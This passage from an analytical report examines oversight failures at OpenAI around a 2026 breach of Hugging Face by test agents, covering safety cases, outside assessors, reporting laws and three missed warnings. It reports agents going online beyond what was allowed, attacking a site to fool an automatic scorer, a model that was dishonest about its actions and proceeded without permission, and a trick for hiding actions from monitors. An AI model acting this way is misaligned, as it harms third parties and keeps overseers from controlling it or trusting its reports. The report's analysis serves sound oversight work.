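A safety case could help with warnings because it puts assumptions in writing. A case for the training runs in May would presumably have included the claim that agents could reach the internet only where OpenAI allowed it. The team that saw agents online on May 26 would then have had evidence against a specific claim in an approved document, and whoever approved it would have been an obvious person to tell.

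Safety cases could also become defensive paperwork. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, so they treated the work as a formality and missed the hazard. When OpenAI published guidelines for training in September, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

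Internal reviews have changed at least one decision. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Neither fault is among the dangerous capabilities in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI was not simply applying a threshold. It also gave up fairly little by cancelling the model, because the predecessor was less than a month old.

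It is less clear how much the senior bodies take part. OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. In September that committee gained a well-qualified member, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI. He confirmed in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he had joined both the committee and the foundation's board. He is also a non-voting observer on the operating company's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

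Christiano wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who believes that will probably question a reassuring summary. He would also have recognised what a message board run by agents might mean, but only if somebody had told him about it. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is sensible advice about a committee whose work outsiders mostly can't see.

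Internal auditors could give directors information that doesn't come through management. They are employees, but they report to the board, choose their own samples and check whether people follow the rules. Most of the frameworks in the SaferAI study lack internal audit.

An auditor at OpenAI could pick 30 closed security alerts at random and follow each one from the first message to the last decision, checking who learned of it and who should have. If one alert in ten had got stuck between teams, the sample would contain at least one such case about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Such an audit in early 2026 might have exposed the poor contact between research and security staff, and the auditor wouldn't have needed to know much about AI. But it would not have helped with an alert that came in the same night, and auditors who own shares in the company have some of the same incentives as its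 other staff.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best test so far of what invited outsiders can do. Wijk and colleagues, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine as June 26 to July 13.

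The original plan was a single two-day visit. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. These overlapped with the earlier set and were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would probably have published a mistaken account in good faith.

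With the larger set, they could establish how many agents took part, how the agents organised themselves, and why the agents attacked. To check whether OpenAI had left much out, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was useful because it didn't depend on OpenAI's word.

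They also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. There was too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though Sol had taken part in the attack and its analysis was often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were effective.

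They also couldn't say how OpenAI had handled its warnings. The agreed period included the warnings of June 27 and July 5 but not the one of May 26, and all seven questions were about the models and the test, not what employees knew or decided. This was the only independent investigation of the breach, so it was left to OpenAI to examine its own conduct.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the engagement. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, no further redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during editing, though they stood by their findings. An assessor who needs a company's permission to return depends on that company, even if the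 assessor refuses payment.

Outside assessors have found faults that insiders missed. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers found a trick agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. This time they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

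Developers reasonably worry that assessors with this kind of access could carry secrets to competitors. In the pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers and kept their devices on the premises. These measures limit leaks, but they also make it harder for an employee to speak with the researchers privately.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

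- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two have agreed only provisionally on a broader test of the monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
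- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The people and subjects are well chosen, but the assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's own models can use Slack once employees start working with them, according to a summary of the company's November policy. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

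The terms for talking to staff matter most for warnings. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an unapproved employee whose manager has ignored a concern can't take it to Apollo in confidence. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

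OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Rules that keep rumours out of published reports are also fair to the company. But Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This means nobody will be assigned to find out why if a team passes over another sign like the one in June.

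OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, although it could build on these pilots. The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR come closer. Whether Anthropic has kept its pledge depends on what METR can read, whom it can talk to and what it can publish in practice.

### Reporting laws and unreleased models

Companies can withdraw voluntary access, so several governments have made some reporting compulsory. The July attack came mainly from an unreleased research model, so it matters whether these rules cover unreleased models as well as products.

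| Rule | Main duty | Does it cover models that a company never releases? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes, but few incidents qualify |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Probably, since it largely follows California's approach |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Unclear; it may depend on what a developer's own framework covers |
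| EU code of practice | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly not, because EU law applies to models on the European market |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies | Probably, if the evaluators can see research as well as products |

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a large developer's published framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies its procedures to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

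The larger obstacle is the statute's narrow definition of an incident. In *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, Jacobs gives autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour as examples of what companies must report, but the statute is narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the breach counts, and the port sweep on June 27 would clearly not have counted.

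The deadlines also start only when a company knows something has happened. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference to Google, which didn't know about its May break-ins until late July.

General law has reached further in one respect, because Bonta's office could issue a subpoena, and did so in October. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that his suit, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and alleges that it ignored or missed signs before the breach. The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. METR and Redwood had no mandate to look for such a pattern. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab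 has found, and no court has ruled yet.

Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how the company runs its tests, or to give up profits, would matter far more.

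Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the three state laws, said in September that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and they asked developers to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body for early 2027. OpenAI has also backed mandatory national rules and two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Auditing standards could help with the METR problem if they let an assessor publish a harsh report without risking the next invitation.

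### Three dates in 2026

A practical test of each repair is whether it would have changed what people did on the three days when OpenAI's staff had evidence in front of them. The answers below are judgements and assume that people follow the new rules.

| Repair | May 26: a team sees agents online, with little effect | June 27: on-call staff let the test continue | July 5: staff start fixing the server; tests resume two days later |
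|---|---|---|---|
| List of behaviours to escalate, with decision rights | Probably, if the team reported it | Probably, because of the message board | Probably, because someone must approve the restart |
| Wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule | Probably | Uncertain; staff might have called it a false alarm | Little; staff took the server offline anyway |
| Control Room | No | No; nobody had decided to stop | Little |
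| Safety cases | Possibly | Possibly | Probably, if a restart needs a new case |
| Christiano on the safety committee | No | No | Only if someone told the committee |
| Internal audit, or audits like Illinois's | Only through an earlier audit | Only through an earlier audit | Only through an earlier audit |
| Embedded assessors on the November terms | Possibly, if they were studying that run | Unlikely | Unlikely |
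| Incident-reporting laws | No | No | Probably not |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Possibly | Unlikely, unless they saw alerts as they came in | Possibly, if they reviewed the restart |

The changes would have helped most with the restart, because a named person who had to approve resuming the tests would have had time and reason to ask what the agents had been doing. Requiring that approval is also one of the least disruptive changes on the list, since it delays work only after a serious incident, and then by a few days.

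The wider controls were more disruptive. After the breach, OpenAI halted a large number of research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and many were still waiting in mid-August, according to Help Net Security. Safety research also had to be moved, though OpenAI gave it priority. If pauses become frequent, they will delay some research into making models safer.

OpenAI wrote its new rules after studying these three dates, so the rules can be expected to fit them. The next warning may involve a behaviour that isn't on the list. Staff would then again have to decide whether something odd is worth a phone call, and how a company treats people who call unnecessarily would matter more than the protocol.

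The reporting laws do worst on this test, partly because they weren't designed to do what it measures. They require companies to tell governments about harm the companies have already recognised. But OpenAI's public disclosure did prompt the searches that uncovered other developers' incidents. A legal duty to search old test records regularly and publish the findings would probably uncover more than cutting a reporting deadline from 15 days to three.
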